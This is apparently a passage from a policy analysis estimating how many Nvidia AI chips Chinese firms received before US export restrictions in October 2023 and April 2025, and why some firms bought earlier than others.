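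At the end of October 2023, after the new rules had been issued, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had over $5 billion of orders for 2024, all of them at risk, according to Lim. This last figure is most likely the August figure of $4 billion plus later orders.

| Reported in 2023 | Buyers | Amount | Status | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
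| June | ByteDance | Over $1 billion; 100,000 cards | Ordered, with an unknown part delivered | LatePost, in Pandaily |
| June | Unnamed cloud company | At least 1 billion yuan | Ordered | LatePost, in TechNode |
| August | Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba | $1 billion, including about 100,000 A800s | Ordered for 2023 | *Financial Times*, in Data Center Dynamics |
| August | The same four | $4 billion, including ByteDance's 70,000 A800s | Ordered for 2024 | *Financial Times*, in Data Center Dynamics |
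| Late October | Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and others | Over $5 billion | Ordered for 2024, then blocked | *Wall Street Journal*, in Lim |

### How 30 days' notice became six

The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November, after 30 days' notice, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered chips ranging from the A100 and H800 to the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

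The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was bringing forward some 2024 orders before the rules took effect. This was legal and apparently normal. Tom's Hardware noted that the US government usually allows a few weeks for goods that customers have already ordered and sometimes paid for.

On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement already applied to its most powerful data centre chips, although the rule's general start date did not change. Nvidia had to stop shipping the A800 and H800, but it did not list the RTX 4090 among the products affected immediately.

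The loss fell on the buyers, because Nvidia could send the same chips to customers in other countries. In Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expected no meaningful effect on near-term results because worldwide demand was so strong. A year earlier, by contrast, Nvidia had written off stock for lack of Chinese demand.

In February 2024, Kress said that the US government had not granted Nvidia a licence to ship restricted products to China, Fortune (2024) reported. China's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue had fallen to a mid-single-digit percentage, from as much as a quarter, and part of what remained came from new chips that did not need a licence. Almost all of the $4 billion to $5 billion of orders for 2024 therefore probably went undelivered. Nvidia may have brought some deliveries forward before 23 October,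 but it had only six days to do so, so the amount was probably small.

### What the buyers received

The narrowest estimate of deliveries combines a newspaper report that the four largest buyers had ordered $1 billion of chips for 2023 with another that Nvidia had completed its 2023 orders by October. If both are right, the four buyers received about 100,000 A800s, or 32,000 H100 equivalents.

That is probably too low. The *Financial Times* described the $1 billion in August as chips due for delivery that year, and it may not include what Nvidia had shipped in the first half. Nor does it give a number for H800s, although several firms clearly had them:

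- Tencent had what its president called "a pretty good inventory" of them, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent stockpiled Nvidia AI chips for a couple of generations*.
- Alibaba built a network for training language models on H800s, as An and colleagues note in their survey of other companies' clusters.
- DeepSeek had about 10,000 on Patel and colleagues' estimate. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the view from China*, a translated summary of a private discussion among Chinese industry figures, puts the number at possibly 3,000.

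Among smaller buyers, Kuaishou reportedly had 10,000 A800s by September, and the start-up 01.AI had also built up a stock of chips.

Nvidia's sales to China, which exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, allow a wider estimate. One billion dollars bought about 30,000 H100 equivalents, whether a firm chose A800s or H800s. An A800 cost $10,000 and counts as 0.32 of an H100 equivalent, so a full equivalent cost about $31,000, while an H800 cost slightly less than $36,000. If all the sales had been A800s and H800s, they would have amounted to about 270,000 H100 equivalents. The true figure must be lower, because the sales include graphics cards for gamers and other products.

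A middle estimate assumes that China accounted for a quarter of Nvidia's data centre revenue, which was $3.83 billion in the quarter to October 2022. At that rate, China would have spent nearly $4 billion over four quarters, enough for about 115,000 H100 equivalents. Some of this money went on networking equipment and lesser chips, but the estimate is probably still too low because Nvidia's data centre revenue grew steeply during 2023. A reasonable but rough guess for the whole country seems to be somewhere above 100,000 H100 equivalents.

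This is at least four times the compute of all the A100s in China, even if there were twice as many as Yin estimated. So for most firms, the chips bought before August 2022 were a minor part of what they owned by the end of 2023. Purchases before the A100 deadline therefore cannot support the early-stock view, except perhaps for High-Flyer. It had roughly 2,700 H100 equivalents in A100s and another 3,000 to 10,000 in H800s, so A100s made up between about a fifth and almost half of the compute it had bought legally by the end of 2023.

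The October 2023 deadline is a better candidate for explaining the compute gap. The blocked orders, worth over $5 billion, would have supplied about 150,000 H100 equivalents, perhaps more than China had received in the entire window before the deadline. Firms got their chips only if Nvidia had filled their orders by October, because orders due in 2024 were cancelled. ByteDance received some of its chips but never got tens of thousands of the A800s it had ordered.

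### The delay in closing A800 and H800 sales

Most of these deliveries took place after December 2022. Former officials told CSIS that the US government already knew by then that its rule was not working, but BIS did not act until October 2023. In December 2022, the A800 had been on sale for about a month, Nvidia expected weak Chinese demand through January, and H800 production was three months away. The large orders that LatePost described came after the Spring Festival. If the government had stopped sales in January 2023, Chinese firms would have received some A800s but no H800s.

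Drafting a general rule takes months, which partly excuses the delay. But the government could stop sales of a particular chip without one, as it had with the A100 in August 2022 and did again on 23 October 2023. CSIS relies here on former officials' recollections, and what was clear to some of them in December may not have been agreed policy across the government. Still, the problem was public by March 2023. In comments to Chen published that month, Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained that the rule allowed Nvidia to sell more powerful chips to China if it slowed their links, and that it could in theory do this with the H100. Nvidia began making the H800, an H100 with slower links, the same month.

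The delay did not help all buyers equally. Firms had 16 weeks' informal warning, from the *Wall Street Journal*'s report in late June to the announcement on 17 October, compared with the official six days. But four fifths of the orders in the August report were for delivery in 2024. Nvidia could not make chips fast enough for a firm that began ordering in July to count on receiving them by October. Such a firm probably got few or none unless it paid dealers' prices for chips already in China. The firms that did best had ordered in the spring, before the warning. The rule-design view needs correcting on this point, because firms had to have ordered early even when the sale was legal and they had large budgets.

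## The H20 orders before the April 2025 restriction

After the US government stopped sales of the A800 and H800 in October 2023, the H20 became the main Nvidia AI chip that Chinese firms could legally buy. They received far more H20s than A800s and H800s combined. But as in 2023, most chips in the last and largest round of orders never arrived.

### About a million chips in 2024

The H20 began shipping in February 2024 and sold poorly at first. Huawei's Ascend 910B was roughly 10 percent faster, and Nvidia had so many H20s to sell that it cut the price, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions*. Demand then recovered. By July, SemiAnalysis was forecasting that Nvidia would ship over one million H20s to China that year, worth more than $12 billion, TechNode (2024) reported. In December, the analyst Claus Aasholm said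 H20 sales were growing 50 percent a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware.

The usual estimate of actual shipments in 2024 is also about one million chips, worth over $12 billion. Reuters' *Nvidia's H20 chip orders jump as Chinese firms adopt DeepSeek's AI models* attributes it only to "analysts". The estimate is so close to SemiAnalysis' forecast that it may be that forecast repeated after the fact.

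Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, which are based on Nvidia's reported revenue, provide a partial check. They rise from about 139,000 H20s in the first quarter of 2024 to 325,000 in the fourth, and total 963,000 for the year. They are not fully independent, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the Reuters report among its sources for the price of an H20. Nvidia's total sales to China, including gaming cards and other products, were $17 billion in the year to 26 January 2025, according to The Information. At $12,000 each, Nvidia could have sold at most about 1.4 million H20s for that amount.

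Those 963,000 H20s amount to about 144,000 H100 equivalents. By the same method, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 237,000 A800s and H800s, or 155,000 H100 equivalents, during the previous buying window, the year before the October 2023 deadline. A single year of H20 sales therefore provided almost as much arithmetic speed as those earlier chips and about six times as much memory bandwidth, which matters more for running finished models.

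The October 2023 rule therefore did little to stop Chinese firms from adding compute for inference, but training capacity was harder to expand. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that many large models still relied on H100s and H800s bought earlier, and that running out of those chips could seriously hinder the training of advanced models. A firm that had not bought H800s in time could still be short of good training chips even if it bought as many H20s as it could afford.

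### The surge in early 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek became famous worldwide for models that rivalled Western ones at a much lower cost. Other Chinese companies rushed to offer these models to their own users and needed chips to run them.

On 25 February, Reuters reported that this demand was pushing up H20 orders, citing six people familiar with the matter. Two of them said Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had "significantly increased" their orders since January. A source at a large server maker said smaller companies in healthcare and education were also buying servers with H20s and DeepSeek's models, whereas previously only rich financial and telecoms firms had bought AI servers. None of the sources said how many chips anyone had ordered.

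By March, H20 chips were running short. H3C, one of China's largest server makers, warned clients that its stock was nearly gone, according to a notice described in Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*. H3C expected new shipments by mid-April and planned to give priority to stable, long-term customers whose orders were more profitable. After the story appeared, H3C denied issuing the notice. But a distributor also described a shortage, and said that chips promised to it had gone to other buyers at higher prices. In such a market, a small firm with no history as a customer would probably have been among the last to get chips, even though it could legally buy them.

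The Information then reported that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, according to two people with direct knowledge of the transactions. This was nearly as much as Nvidia had earned from all its sales to China in the previous twelve months. Some coverage treated the orders as purchases. Shilov (2025), in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*, wrote that the companies had "spent" the $16 billion, and compared it with average quarterly sales in China of about $4.27 billion. The comparison shows how unusual the orders were, but The Information had stressed that Nvidia would benefit only if it could deliver the chips in time.

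After the restriction, Nikkei Asia cited a person briefed on the matter as saying that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked Nvidia for about one million H20s as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May. Another source valued the orders at over $12 billion and said that several billion dollars' worth had shipped before the cut-off.

The two reports almost certainly cover many of the same orders, so their figures should not be added together. At $12,000 a chip, $16 billion would buy about 1.3 million H20s, the number IFP said the three companies were awaiting. The roughly 300,000 chips missing from Nikkei Asia's figure could be routine orders that its source did not count as rushed, or chips due after May. Either way, the three companies wanted about as many H20s within five months as all of China had received in 2024.

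### What Nvidia delivered before 9 April

Nvidia's accounts are the best evidence of how many chips reached China. Its quarter ran from 27 January to 27 April 2025, and the government imposed the licence requirement on 9 April, so Nvidia could ship H20s without a licence for about ten weeks. It sold $4.6 billion of them in those weeks. At $12,000 each, that is roughly 380,000 chips, or 57,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's price range for 2025, $10,000 to $13,000, gives a total between about 350,000 and 460,000 chips.

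The $4.6 billion is 29 percent of the $16 billion that buyers had reportedly ordered. Nvidia could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s in the same quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

| Period | Value of H20s | Chips at $12,000 each | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over $12 billion | About 1 million | Delivered (analysts' estimate) | Reuters |
| January to March 2025 | At least $16 billion | About 1.3 million | Ordered | The Information |
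| Wanted by the end of May 2025 | Over $12 billion | About 1 million | Ordered, partly delivered | Nikkei Asia |
| 27 January to 9 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | About 380,000 | Delivered | Nvidia |
| 9 to 27 April 2025 | $2.5 billion | About 210,000 | Blocked | Nvidia |
| 28 April to 27 July 2025 | About $8 billion | About 670,000 | Expected sales, lost | Nvidia |

The last three rows add up to $15.1 billion, which makes The Information's figure more believable. The match could be partly coincidence, because Nvidia's $8 billion was a forecast and may have included orders that customers had not yet placed.

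Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for what it had spent, or had promised its suppliers, on H20s it could no longer sell in China. The charge does not include lost sales. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, tied it to orders received before 9 April. That suggests many of the orders were firm enough for Nvidia to start buying parts. Nvidia had first expected a $5.5 billion charge but found it could reuse some of the materials.

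The comparison between $4.6 billion and $16 billion is rough, for several reasons:

- **The periods differ.** The Information counted orders from 1 January to 31 March, while Nvidia's quarter began on 27 January. Chips that arrived in the first 26 days of January are in the previous quarter's accounts. If deliveries continued at the late 2024 rate in Epoch AI's table, about 90,000 H20s arrived in those days. Including them raises the total to roughly 470,000 chips, still only about 35 percent of the number ordered.
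- **Some deliveries filled older orders.** Buyers had probably ordered some of the chips that arrived in early 2025 during the previous year. The share of the new orders that Nvidia filled could therefore be well under 29 percent.
- **The buyers differ.** Nvidia's figure covers every H20 customer, including server makers such as H3C that sell to smaller firms. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received only part of the 380,000 chips, and neither Nvidia nor the press reports give a breakdown.
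- **A sale is not an installed chip.** Epoch AI explains in *AI Chip Sales* that delivered chips can take additional time to come online in a data centre.

None of these problems is big enough to change the main result, that Chinese buyers got well under half of what they had ordered.

The rush also had little effect on total deliveries. Epoch AI's estimate for the last three months of 2024 is equivalent to about $3.9 billion of H20s at the same price. Nvidia shipped faster in early 2025, but the restriction cut its quarter short, so the total was only modestly higher. Without the restriction, Nvidia would have sold $7.1 billion of H20s in the quarter, so most of the increase had not yet been delivered when the restriction took effect.

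As a result, the chips that firms had bought throughout 2024 mattered more than the rush of orders in early 2025. Nvidia had delivered about 1.4 million H20s to China by 9 April 2025, around two thirds of them before the end of 2024. A firm that had been buying steadily since spring 2024 was much better off than one that placed a huge order in February or March 2025. This favours the continuing-access view over the idea that a well-timed purchase made the difference, although a steady buyer of H20s was also stocking up early for the period after April 2025.

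The rule-design view had worked well for the 2022 and 2023 deadlines, when a firm's stock only had to last until the next legal chip arrived. In April 2025, however, Nvidia had no replacement ready. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said on the May call that the company could not scale back its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H20, any further to comply.

### Precaution or current demand

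Accounts differ on why firms ordered so much. In February, Reuters' sources attributed the orders to DeepSeek. Reuters added that the threat of new US controls could be a factor, since the Trump administration was already considering a restriction on the H20. Nolan (2025), retelling the report in *Nvidia gets a boost from China’s DeepSeek ahead of earnings*, dropped some of this caution and wrote that the boom was mainly due to DeepSeek and not to fear of regulation.

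After the restriction, an executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that every major firm had been stockpiling H20s and that the industry had widely expected the ban. The executive also cited the chip's strong performance as a reason to buy it. An executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud business met both customers after the announcement and found them "very calm". Both told the supplier they still planned to build more data centres that year.

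Both sets of sources had reasons to slant their accounts. In February, buyers still hoping to receive their chips would not have wanted the US government to know they were rushing to order before a ban. By late April, having foreseen the ban made buyers look good. The timing is better evidence. According to Nikkei Asia, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for a possible H20 restriction in 2024, before demand for DeepSeek's models took off. If so, that demand cannot fully explain the orders.

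DeepSeek did create real demand, though. Tencent began adding DeepSeek's models to WeChat in February, which sharply increased Tencent's need for compute. The small firms buying servers for the first time also had an immediate use for them. A hospital software company, for example, is very unlikely to have been stockpiling chips.

The requested delivery date may be the strongest sign that the three companies feared a ban. They ordered one million H20s, which Nikkei Asia described as roughly a full year's supply, and wanted them by the end of May. A firm that didn't fear a ban would normally spread such an order over the year, because the chips need buildings and power, and newer models might become available. But "a full year's supply" presumably reflects the rate of buying in 2024. If DeepSeek had tripled the companies' needs, a million chips would have lasted only four months.

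Plausibly, DeepSeek raised the number of chips firms wanted, while the threat of a ban made them want delivery immediately. Suppose demand had doubled from the late 2024 rate of about 325,000 chips a quarter. The 1.3 million chips on order would then have covered six months, and about half of them would have been for use after the first quarter. The doubling is only an illustration, because there is no good measure of how much demand rose. It suggests that firms could have placed a large part of the orders as a precaution even if DeepSeek had doubled their need for compute.

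The *stockpile* was much smaller, since it includes only delivered chips beyond current need. China received about 380,000 H20s between 27 January and 9 April, compared with about 250,000 at the late 2024 rate. The surplus would have been roughly 130,000 chips, or under 20,000 H100 equivalents, if need had not grown, and zero if need had grown by half. The late 2024 rate could easily be off by a quarter, and firms may already have been buying more than they needed by then, so the true surplus could be larger. Individual firms could also have built large reserves while others went short. The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump* probably overstates the stockpiling by linking the whole $4.6 billion to customers who were stockpiling before the restriction, since much of it would likely have been sold anyway.

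Besides ordering early, Chinese companies were looking into buying Nvidia chips outside China, setting up overseas affiliates and working with telecoms operators, according to Nikkei Asia's sources. The April requirement also applied to their overseas subsidiaries, but the companies could still rent chips from foreign owners.

### The reopening that brought few sales

In July 2025, as part of a truce in its trade war with China, the US government signalled that it might allow H20 sales again. It began reviewing licence applications late that month, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). In August, the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

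Quartz reported that by the end of August the government had approved some Chinese customers, but Nvidia had not shipped anything under the new licences. Kress noted that the government had not published a regulation codifying the 15 percent arrangement. *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) quotes Nvidia's warning to investors that paying such a share could expose it to lawsuits and raise its costs.

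Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China for the quarter to 27 July. It sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere, though Kress had told investors in May that the chip had no market outside China. At $12,000 each, that was more than 50,000 chips meant for Chinese buyers.

Gordon cites reports by Bloomberg and the *Financial Times* that Chinese officials were now also pressing local companies, especially those with government links, to stop buying Nvidia's chips. The officials questioned whether the chips were secure, after discussions in the United States about adding back doors and kill switches to prevent smuggling. Nvidia denied that its products contained either. Beijing also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, since fewer H20 sales left more of the market to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

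Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China in the quarter to 26 October if "geopolitical" issues eased, according to Fortune (2025). It sold about $50 million, or some 4,000 chips. On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* also cites the limited quantities of H20 exports that the US government had approved. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no sales of data centre processors to China. In December, the US government announced that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200.

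Firms that had not bought H20s before the April restriction therefore gained almost nothing from the change in US policy. The lack of orders is poor evidence that Chinese firms already had enough chips, because Beijing was telling them not to buy.

### ByteDance's unused chips

ByteDance was China's largest buyer of Nvidia chips in 2025, The Information reported, citing three people with first-hand knowledge. It was hoarding the chips because it feared that Washington might suddenly cut off supply, and because it needed compute for more than a billion users. Two sources also told Nikkei Asia that ByteDance was among the most aggressive buyers before the April restriction.

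The Information's report does not establish how many chips ByteDance had or whether they were all H20s. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million AI cards to China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Only about 470,000 H20s had arrived by 9 April, and very few came later, so most of the cards in IDC's count must have been other models, unless IDC counted shipments differently, for example by recording servers when they reached the final customer. ByteDance may have been the largest buyer as much because of these other cards as because of the H20.

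Chinese regulators then blocked ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, leaving it with chips it could not use, two ByteDance employees told The Information. ByteDance could presumably keep running the Nvidia chips in its existing data centres. Because unused chips add no compute, counting every chip ByteDance had bought would overstate its lead over firms that had ordered too late.

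## Why some firms bought early and others came late

ByteDance could act on its fear of a ban because it also had money, more than a billion users and direct dealings with Nvidia. Many Chinese AI firms lacked at least one of these, and US rules barred some from buying at all. A firm might therefore have held many Nvidia chips when a buying window closed because it foresaw US policy, had cash, had a use for the chips, could buy directly from Nvidia, or was legally eligible when others were not.

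Before August 2022, few Chinese firms had a use for thousands of AI chips, which seems to be the main reason so few bought them. After the release of ChatGPT, almost every AI developer wanted chips, and who got them depended largely on cash and access to Nvidia. Foresight probably mattered less than either, because by the time firms were clearly buying out of fear of a ban, much of the industry shared that fear.

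| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight about US policy | The firm bought more than it needed before any public warning, and gave export controls as its reason at the time | It bought for work already under way, or only after a public warning |
| Available cash | Rich firms bought, while poorer ones with similar plans did not | Richer firms held back while a poorer one bought |
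| A use for the chips | Purchases followed the firm's workload, and the chips were soon busy | The chips stood idle |
| Direct access to Nvidia | Of two firms with similar budgets, the one that dealt with Nvidia got more chips, or got them sooner | Nvidia's big customers also had to buy from dealers |
| Legal eligibility | A firm with cash and a use for the chips could not get a US licence | The firm could have bought legally but did not |

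By 2023 the largest internet companies had the money, need, contacts and legal right to buy, so we can't tell from their purchases alone which mattered most. It is more useful to compare them with firms that lacked one of the four.

### Who had a use for 10,000 chips in 2021

Cash does not seem to have decided which firms bought early. When High-Flyer, a hedge fund, built its A100 cluster in 2021, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were much richer and could legally buy the same chip. Yet at most five Chinese companies, including High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 GPUs of any kind by spring 2023.

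Liang Wenfeng, High-Flyer's founder, told 于 that demand for cloud companies' compute was scattered until 2022. Self-driving car developers then began renting machines for training and could afford them, so some cloud companies built the infrastructure. Liang thought large companies rarely buy for pure research because they follow business demand. High-Flyer, by contrast, had started testing and planning for the A100 very early.

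Chen Yunwen, founder of the Chinese software company DataGrand, gave a similar account to Liang's in *Lack of High-End GPUs Stymies Chinese ChatGPT-Like Bot Developers* (Qian, 2023), saying that almost nothing in China needed so much compute before large language models. Neither man was neutral, since Liang was promoting a new AI company and Chen was explaining a shortage at his own. But they had different businesses and no obvious reason to agree on this point.

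ByteDance's hardware fits their account. According to An and colleagues, ByteDance first trained on a mix of ordinary processors and plug-in graphics cards. Only after large language models arrived did it build a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, similar in design to Nvidia's own servers.

High-Flyer wanted the chips for research, since its trading needed only a few cards, and it could pay for that research itself. The fund managed about 100 billion yuan in 2021. That money belonged to its clients, but a 1 percent fee would have brought in 1 billion yuan a year, which was the cost of the whole cluster. A start-up with the same plan would have had trouble raising the money. Liang told Yu that many venture capitalists were wary of funding research because they wanted products on the market quickly.

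Buying chips also made sense only for a firm that expected to keep them in use. An and colleagues estimate that renting compute from a cloud company for about two years can cost as much as buying a dedicated cluster. A firm unsure whether it would still be training models in two years had good reason to rent.

Many richer companies were still unsure after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Liang later said investors and large technology firms in China had thought the gap with the United States was too wide and had concentrated on applications (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*). Liang's early bet on large models therefore seems to have mattered more than any view he held about US policy.

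Chinese companies had some warning that the US government might cut off supplies, because it had restricted sales to several Chinese AI companies in 2019. If that warning had driven purchases, the internet companies should have stockpiled A100s on a large scale. The Wire China's vague report of stockpiling before the ban is weak evidence that they did. High-Flyer's purchase is well documented, but the company seems to have had other motives.

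### Cash and access to Nvidia in 2023

Feng reported in *China's Big Tech firms scramble for advanced chips amid US sanctions* that China had at least 79 language models with more than 1 billion parameters by 2023, and that each needed hundreds or even thousands of advanced chips to train. At 1,000 chips each, training them all at once would have taken 79,000 chips, about twice the number of A100s that Megvii's Yin Qi thought China had. The real need was lower, because many of these models were small and one set of chips can train several in turn. Still, so many developers had a use for chips that need alone could not explain which of them got chips.

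The firms differed far more in how much cash they had. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together made capital investments of 50.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2024, up 121.6 percent on a year earlier, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, which summarises two Chinese magazine articles. That implies they spent about 22.8 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) in the first half of 2023, when the A800 and H800 were on sale. Part of that paid for land and buildings, but the total was nearly three times the 8.4 billion yuan that Zhipu, one of the best-funded start-ups, raised from investors in total before it went public.

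Large companies also had better access to Nvidia. An industry insider quoted by Li said that negotiating with Nvidia's China office was quite different from talking to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the United States. Smaller buyers depended on dealers, who charged more.

But direct access did not guarantee enough chips. In August 2023, a strategic planner at a leading Chinese technology company said the company had been buying A100s, A800s, H100s and H800s on the open market at 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices. It had also bought leftover stock from small distributors, ChinaTalk reports. Nvidia had always needed a licence to sell the H100 in China, so some of these chips had presumably come through unofficial channels.

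These prices roughly show what direct access was worth. With $100 million, a firm could buy 10,000 A800s at Nvidia's price but only 5,000 to 6,700 from dealers charging 1.5 to 2 times as much. That was a serious disadvantage, but the difference in budgets between an internet company and a start-up was many times larger.

The greater benefit of access may have been getting chips before the October 2023 deadline. An established customer that ordered in spring had a good chance of receiving its chips in time, whereas a start-up that raised money in summer had to wait its turn or buy from a dealer.

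Kuaishou reportedly had 10,000 A800s, though it was not one of Nvidia's four biggest Chinese customers. It was an established video company with revenue and its own use for AI chips, so its case is better evidence that cash and need mattered than that any firm could buy.

For 2023, it is harder to tell whether firms bought chips because they expected tighter rules or because they needed the chips anyway. Some that ordered in the spring may have expected the rules, but the race to match ChatGPT was reason enough to order. By the summer, when fear of a ban was widespread, it was largely too late to order from Nvidia.

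Foresight helped firms that could already pay for chips and get their orders filled first. The best evidence of foresight is that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for the H20 restriction in 2024. Many smaller firms probably saw it coming too, but they could not order billions of dollars' worth of chips.

### Firms that US rules barred from buying

Some Chinese AI companies were on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which controlled goods may not be exported without a licence. They could not legally buy Nvidia chips without one, however early they saw the need.

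The US Bureau of Industry and Security added SenseTime and Megvii, both known for facial recognition, and iFlytek, a speech recognition company, to the Entity List on 9 October 2019. *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named them among eight companies and 20 police and government bodies. The Bureau accused the companies of enabling repression and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The listing was unrelated to large language models, which hardly anyone was building at the time.

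It covered much more than the later chip rules did. The listed companies needed a licence for every item subject to US export regulations, whatever its speed, and officials would presume refusal for most items. The requirement also covered transfers within China, so a listed company could not avoid it by buying from a Chinese dealer. Only goods already on their way that day could still be delivered under the old rules.

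The A100 went on sale in 2020, after the October 2019 listings, and the A800, H800 and H20 followed later. The listed companies could therefore never buy any of these chips without a licence. Even if a manager at SenseTime had correctly predicted every later restriction, the company could not have placed an ordinary order with Nvidia for them. Foresight would have helped only if the company had used it to buy older chips before it was listed.

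However, a listing does not prove that a company had few chips. Conventus Law (2019), a legal news service, noted that the licence requirement did not automatically extend to legally distinct parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, although it urged caution. An unlisted affiliate might therefore have been able to buy chips that the listed company could not. Yin Qi complained about the national shortage of A100s. His complaint is consistent with his company, Megvii, having trouble buying them, but many unlisted companies had the same complaint.

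Zhipu joined the Entity List much later, on 16 January 2025. The US government said the company was advancing China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). Zhipu too needed a licence for everything subject to US export rules, with a presumption of refusal. The rule named ten companies in the Zhipu group, at addresses in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Nanjing, which made it much harder to buy through an affiliate.

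The Entity List cannot explain any shortage at Zhipu in 2022 or 2023, when the company could still buy on the same legal terms as ByteDance. It could also buy H20s for about 11 months after they began shipping. The listing then blocked it from buying during the last 12 weeks before the April 2025 restriction, when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were placing their largest orders.

Zhipu said the listing would not significantly affect its business because it had all the core technology it needed to develop models, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. This is weak evidence that it also had enough chips, because Zhipu relied on investors and customers and had reason to reassure them.

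Legal eligibility mattered a great deal for a few companies, but it can't explain the gap between firms such as ByteDance and Moonshot, which were both free to buy in 2023.

### When the latecomers started and got their money

Some latecomers did not exist when the A100 was on sale. Others existed but had too little money for a large purchase.

| Firm | Started | Before the August 2022 letter | Before the October 2023 deadline |
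|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | June 2019 | Small budget, with total assets of only about $50 million at the end of 2022 | Much richer, with total assets of about $395 million by the end of 2023 |
| MiniMax | June 2021 | Had raised $81 million | Agreed to raise another $307 million in May and July 2023 |
| Moonshot, Baichuan and StepFun | 2023 | Did not exist | Had less than ten months to raise money, order chips and receive them |

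Moonshot and two other model developers, Baichuan and StepFun, entered the industry after the restriction, so they could not have bought A100s before it. A lack of foresight therefore does not explain why they had none.

Zhipu is a less obvious case. Zawya's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS TECHNOLOGY JSC LTD*, a company profile under Zhipu's registered name, dates its incorporation to 11 June 2019, before the A100 went on sale. Zhipu released a language model with 130 billion parameters in 2022, so it clearly had a use for compute and some access to it, but it lacked money. It spent 84 million yuan (about $12 million) on research and development that year. At $10,000 to $15,000 per chip, that entire budget would have bought only about 800 to 1,200 A100s.

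MiniMax could have bought more chips. It raised $31 million in December 2021 and another $50 million by April 2022, four months before the US government stopped A100 sales. It could not have afforded a stock the size of High-Flyer's, but it could have afforded a thousand A100s, which would have cost $10 million to $15 million. However, MiniMax had begun operating only in January 2022, with just over ten research staff, and spent little more than $80,000 on research that month. Committing a large part of its funds to chips would have been a strange decision for a company of that size.

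By 2023, both companies were in a stronger position. Zhipu's research spending rose to 529 million yuan, about $75 million. MiniMax agreed to raise $257 million in May and $50 million in July, so 10,000 A800s at Nvidia's price would have cost about a third of the new money. But the last payment in the larger round came in December, after the deadline, and a small customer could not count on getting Nvidia's price or prompt delivery. MiniMax had a realistic chance of buying some A800s or H800s, but a much smaller one than Tencent had.

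A firm founded in 2023 could still buy chips in the second window. 01.AI, which started that year, had built up a stock before the October deadline. DeepSeek, also founded in 2023, could use High-Flyer's A100s. A company's age therefore better explains which start-ups had no A100s of their own than which ones missed the H800.

Firms that raised money after the second window closed could not catch up in the same way. By June 2024, investors had valued Moonshot at $3 billion, but Nvidia had been unable to sell A800s and H800s in China for eight months. Moonshot could still legally buy H20s, but they were much worse for training.

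### What the shortages of 2023 and 2024 looked like

In March 2023, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai had 32 A100s for its language model, MOSS, according to Qian. That is about ten H100 equivalents. At peak speed, 32 A100s would take about nine and a half years to complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 would take about 11 days. Qiu Xipeng, a professor in the group, said the lack of compute had held MOSS back.

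MOSS is an example of how little compute a developer might have, but it isn't evidence that starting late caused the shortage. Fudan existed throughout the period when the A100 was on sale, and a university group would not normally buy thousands of chips. Qian also reported that training a model like GPT-3 could cost more than $4 million, which most small and medium-sized companies could not afford, so many developers would have been short of compute even without US restrictions.

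Renting did not solve the problem for everyone. DataGrand's founder said that China's existing cloud platforms offered too little compute and charged too much for it, and hoped that supercomputing centres would rent out theirs. Zhou Ming, founder of the start-up Langboat, agreed that the shortage was widespread but thought better algorithms could reduce how much compute developers needed.

By mid-2024, companies also needed chips to serve users. Citing The Information, Lim (2024) reported in *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* that Moonshot had warned its chatbot's users of possible compute shortages at peak hours. Kuaishou limited how many people could try Kling, its video generation model. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance told corporate customers with heavy workloads to wait in line. ByteDance dismissed the report as "market rumors", and the other four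 companies did not immediately respond to Lim.

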